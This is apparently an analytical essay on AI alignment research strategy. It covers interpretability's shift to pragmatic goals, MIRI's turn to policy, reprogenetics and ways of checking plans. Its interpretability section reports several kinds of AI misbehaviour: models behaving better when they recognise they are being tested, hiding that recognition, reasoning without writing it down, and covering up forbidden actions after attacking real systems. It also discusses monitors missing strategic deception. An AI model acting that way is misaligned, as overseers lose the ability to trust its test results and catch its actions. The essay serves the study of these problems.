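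Karnofsky knew of three main objections: AI might race past human level too quickly, reaching human level might be hard without creating systems with dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might do catastrophic damage even when aligned ones far outnumber them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, all three would be wrong only about 22% of the time. That is consistent with his 10%, and it still leaves catastrophe more likely than not. One of his reasons for hope has also weakened. He noted that the leading models of the time had been trained very little with reinforcement learning, and guessed that this would change for the worse. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on whether they succeed at long tasks.

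On practical questions, Karnofsky disagreed with people who think only a miracle can save humanity and conclude that little matters except buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. He thought many smaller things could help, including security, standards and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that some pessimists preferred their view because it spared them this unpleasant work. Yudkowsky has a similar suspicion about people who assume the hopeful case. Both could be right about some individuals, but their suspicions don't help much in estimating how hard alignment is.

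Yudkowsky's record gives some reason not to adopt his estimate in full. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which the April 2022 post prompted, describes a career guided by dramatic and confident beliefs about technology, the older of which turned out to be wrong. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky relies too much on his own difficulties with alignment, a problem society has spent very little effort on. These are reasons to be less certain that the problem is nearly hopeless, but they don't show that it is tractable. A commenter on the April 2022 post warned that the people most optimistic about a line of research tend to stay with it longest. If so, the researchers who know an approach best will often overrate it.

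The two sets of probabilities in the example could belong to an optimist and a pessimist who agree about what projects A and B would do. Suppose a researcher can't tell which of them is right and gives each equal weight. Medium worlds then have a probability of 11% and hard worlds 59%, so A without its side effect is worth 0.55 points and B is worth 0.59. These values are close enough that the researcher's own skills, or the number of people already working on each project, could easily decide the choice. With the side effect, A is worth about 0.43, and B is clearly better.

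## How does the warning bear on research choices made since?

### A planning exercise

In 2022 the evidence that people slide into convenient assumptions was a few anecdotes. Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum, later saw people do this while testing a planning workshop. He used the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players normally learn how a level works by moving things around. Arnold's participants had to study the level without touching anything, write down a complete plan and give each step a probability before they could play. They aimed to succeed on the first try.

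Three fairly young alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Each decided that the level was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. All three plans failed because the assumptions were false. Each researcher then chose another assumption they wouldn't normally have believed, again gave it about 70%, and failed again. The same thing happened on the third attempt, except that one researcher lowered the estimate to 60%. If these estimates had been accurate and the nine attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about 1 in 38,000.

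Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group and got similar results. A later group, which mixed younger and more experienced AI safety people and included several pessimists, did better. One person solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working. A third gave each of three attempts about even odds of success and was still shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

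The exercise involved only a handful of people and had no comparison group, and puzzle designers mislead players on purpose. But the game was easier than research in one respect, because the level was designed to be solvable. "It's impossible otherwise" was therefore real evidence for an assumption, provided the player had thought of the alternatives. Nobody has guaranteed that alignment is solvable with the ideas researchers now have. The exercise doesn't show how often alignment researchers make this mistake in their work, but it does show that some of them can make it three times in a row while writing down the probabilities.

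Arnold also noticed that he spent a lot of his own practice time on whatever parts of a puzzle were easy to move, which were often irrelevant to the solution. In late 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that something like this had happened to the whole field. In his account, funders and newcomers respond to visible output, which is easier to produce on easy problems, so the people working on easy problems come to dominate. If he is right, a field can come to rely on a hopeful assumption that few of its members chose to make.

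But researchers also discover their mistakes through visible output, as Aaronson argued when he defended work on existing systems. Shah has answered a similar complaint by saying that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest, incremental work. Wentworth's argument is therefore a reason to ask how a productive line of research would prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't answer that question for any particular line.

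### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. In its most ambitious version, researchers try to reverse-engineer the network completely, which might let people inspect a system's aims instead of inferring them from its behaviour. In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky expected such research to yield a speculative warning at best.

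The ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability can prevent a catastrophe only if networks consist of parts that people can understand, researchers understand enough of them in time, and developers act on the findings. Neel Nanda, a founder of the field who works at Google DeepMind, has lost much of his hope for this approach. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

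In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had turned to more modest goals. The team now picks an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It then picks a "proxy task", which is a measurable version of the problem on today's models.

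Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without anything close to a full understanding of the model.

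*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

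These results are better than Yudkowsky forecast. The Sonnet finding was a measurement that overturned a falsely reassuring score. But his forecast was about the period just before AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, and success on today's models is only indirect evidence about that period.

The pragmatic approach may assume a hopeful case of its own. It depends on today's models being similar enough to the dangerous ones for the lessons to carry over, and Google DeepMind accepts that future models will differ in important ways. The team also gives extra weight to scenarios where AGI arrives within two to five years because it considers them the most important to influence, which is the same reasoning about affectable worlds. But the team argues that research with feedback goes faster even if AGI is 20 years away, so its choice doesn't depend on AGI coming soon.

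Researchers working on proxy tasks can get good at the test and lose sight of the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the change of approach, regards this as the main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that chasing metrics crowds out understanding altogether. It also objects that when a tool describes a model's internal states in text, nobody can trace which part of a state produced a given description, and the tool may make up the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Corroborating a few findings in an audit helps with this, but it would be hard to corroborate every alert from a system in daily use.

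Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, raised a more basic objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote that asking how work will pay off within ten years steers people away from deep science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. He later clarified that he doesn't think everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence, and that practical engineering might reduce the risk. But he thinks this would require "getting lucky", which he prefers not to rely on.

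Ngo makes roughly Yudkowsky's charge against people who consider themselves realists. Shah replied that many researchers simply believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk, and he listed several techniques that he thought could make the difference between catastrophe and survival. He also found it odd to combine Ngo's fairly low probability of doom with the view that such work is unreliable, because many things should help in the steep middle of the success curve.

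Shah seems right that this is a disagreement about how hard the problem is, and that nobody is assuming something they disbelieve. It also isn't obvious that deep science needs less luck, since it needs a breakthrough of unknown size before an unknown deadline.

Even if the ambitious version will probably fail, it could still be worth pursuing. For example, if full understanding would be worth ten times as much as a set of partial tools, and the partial tools have a 50% chance of working, the ambitious version is the better bet whenever its chance of success is above 5%. Google DeepMind doesn't ask everyone to abandon it, and calls it "one bet among several". Its claim is about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

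That 5% may also be easier to reach than it looked. Many researchers gave up studying individual neurons because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, was that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition, argued that he and others had misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from his preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the units he examined have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

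Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing whether a system will betray its developers. Still, this is the kind of favourable surprise Yudkowsky wanted people to be ready for, and the field can make much use of it only if some people are still working on complete understanding.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year its interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop working as a way to catch problems, since the new Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems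 without writing its reasoning down. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

These are good reasons to want interpretability to work, but they aren't evidence that it will. A team that badly needs a tool could easily start to treat it as reliable, as Arnold's participants did with the assumptions their plans needed. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey avoids this mistake by saying that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even if they never become reliable enough, they will have helped explain some failures in existing models. That makes the pragmatic work a reasonable bet even for a pessimist, as long as nobody releases a more dangerous system because the monitor looks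 reassuring.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI announced its own change of direction in January 2024. It would still do some alignment research, but would mainly try to persuade major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One could fairly ask whether this is another form of the clever scheme in Yudkowsky's post, since alignment looks hopeless and MIRI has turned to a plan that requires rival governments to give up the most valuable technology in the world.

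*MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's attempt to make sense of the change, puts the chance of humanity giving up strong AI at almost zero. On this reading, MIRI has replaced an improbable technical assumption with an improbable political one. A halt would also have to last until somebody solved alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of ability shouldn't try. They would prefer to make people more intelligent first and have those people work on the problem.

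Suppose there is a 10% chance of a halt, a 50% chance that a halt would last long enough, and a 40% chance that people would then solve alignment. Together these give a 2% chance of success. The figures are only illustrative, but MIRI's plan needs all three steps.

The other reading is that 2% may be the best chance available. MIRI wrote that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* accepts that this makes sense on MIRI's view of the problem, in which it calls the halt the "least-doomed strategy". Yudkowsky warned against forgetting that an assumption is improbable, and MIRI said openly that success was improbable.

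The second reading seems fairer, though it depends on MIRI's very low estimate of the chance that alignment research will succeed. Someone who puts that chance at 20% without a halt has much more to lose if the campaign draws people away from the research. One reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical work. A member of MIRI dissented, arguing that research was still the organisation's greater strength, especially research that could support safety standards.

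MIRI changed its mind because its hope in technical solutions had fallen and because the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. This favourable surprise came in politics, where MIRI had not been looking for one. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that hope tends to come from an unexpected direction, though a single case can't show that this is usual.

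The political assumption has become somewhat less far-fetched since then. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, describe lawmakers, the press and the public debating the chance of an AI catastrophe, though they consider claims of an imminent one spurious. They link to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, and to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". The bill would still have to pass, and even then a US law would fall far short of an international agreement. Pacing development also does not mean stopping it.

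MIRI's plan would also still be partly useful if governments refused to halt. Its fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Governments might want one after a serious accident that humanity survives, and they could build much of it without first agreeing that AI is likely to kill everyone.

### Reprogenetics

Some work can help with alignment only if powerful AI comes late. Reprogenetics, the use of genetic and reproductive technology to influence the traits of future children, is a clear example. Its supporters in the alignment community hope it could produce people intelligent enough to solve problems that today's researchers can't, but those people would first have to grow up. MIRI's researchers, polled in autumn 2023, gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, or about 2032, when a child born in 2027 would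 be five.

In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) assumes that AI capabilities growth tapers off, because of either strong regulation or a technological plateau. TsviBT then asks how much AI systems broadly like today's would speed up biology, and which tasks they might make ten or a hundred times faster. TsviBT wants to know partly because the answer affects strategy for reprogenetics and for making adults more intelligent.

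The value of such planning depends on how likely a slowdown is. Nothing about AI in 2026 suggests that a plateau is close, so reprogenetics, like MIRI's proposed halt, depends mostly on regulation to slow AI down. If a halt of several decades became twice as likely, reprogenetics would become roughly twice as valuable for alignment. A halt is also worth more if somebody has a plan for using the time.

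A reader of MIRI's announcement made a good case for starting such work before any pause, though the reader was writing about mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. A field that already exists when a pause begins can use all of it, which matters if the pause is likely to be short or fragile, but there is no hurry if it is indefinite. Another reader replied that uploading seemed many decades away, and that breeding much more intelligent people through repeated embryo selection would probably take a century or two. If that is right, even a 30-year pause would be too short. Faster laboratory work could shorten the wait, but each child would still need years to grow up, a delay that work on adults avoids.

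If AGI arrives by 2035, reprogenetics will have done almost nothing for alignment. It might still have prevented some inherited disease, which is a good but separate reason to do it. It draws mainly on biologists, so it probably takes little away from other work on reducing AI risk. It may be a sensible long shot for someone with the right skills, but it would be a poor choice for someone who could do useful alignment work now and prefers reprogenetics because the short deadline is too unpleasant to think about.

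### Checking a plan

Arnold recommends that researchers list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if these were false. A list isn't enough, because participants in his own exercise wrote down their assumptions with probabilities, but chose the numbers after deciding that they needed the assumptions to be true. It would be better to estimate each probability before working out how much the plan depends on it, or to ask somebody who has no stake in the plan. Keeping a record also helps, because a person whose last two 70% predictions failed has a reason to doubt the next one.

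The probabilities then have to be multiplied, each estimated on the condition that the earlier assumptions hold. People tend to leave out the last steps. An interpretability researcher may estimate the chance of detecting deception but forget to ask whether the company would delay a release if deception were detected. Someone campaigning for a halt may estimate the chance of a treaty without considering what happens when it ends.

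It also helps to decide in advance what would count against an assumption. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts. For months the team measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed that activity, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be largely false, and the team cut back the work. A political campaign can set similar tests, such as whether any major government has opened negotiations by a certain date.

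Finally, a researcher can ask what would still be useful if a plan's main assumption failed. A method for exposing a model's hidden recognition that it is being tested is useful even if no one ever understands a whole network. A plan that would leave nothing useful may still be worth trying, but its value depends entirely on the probability that the assumption holds, so that probability is the one to check most carefully.
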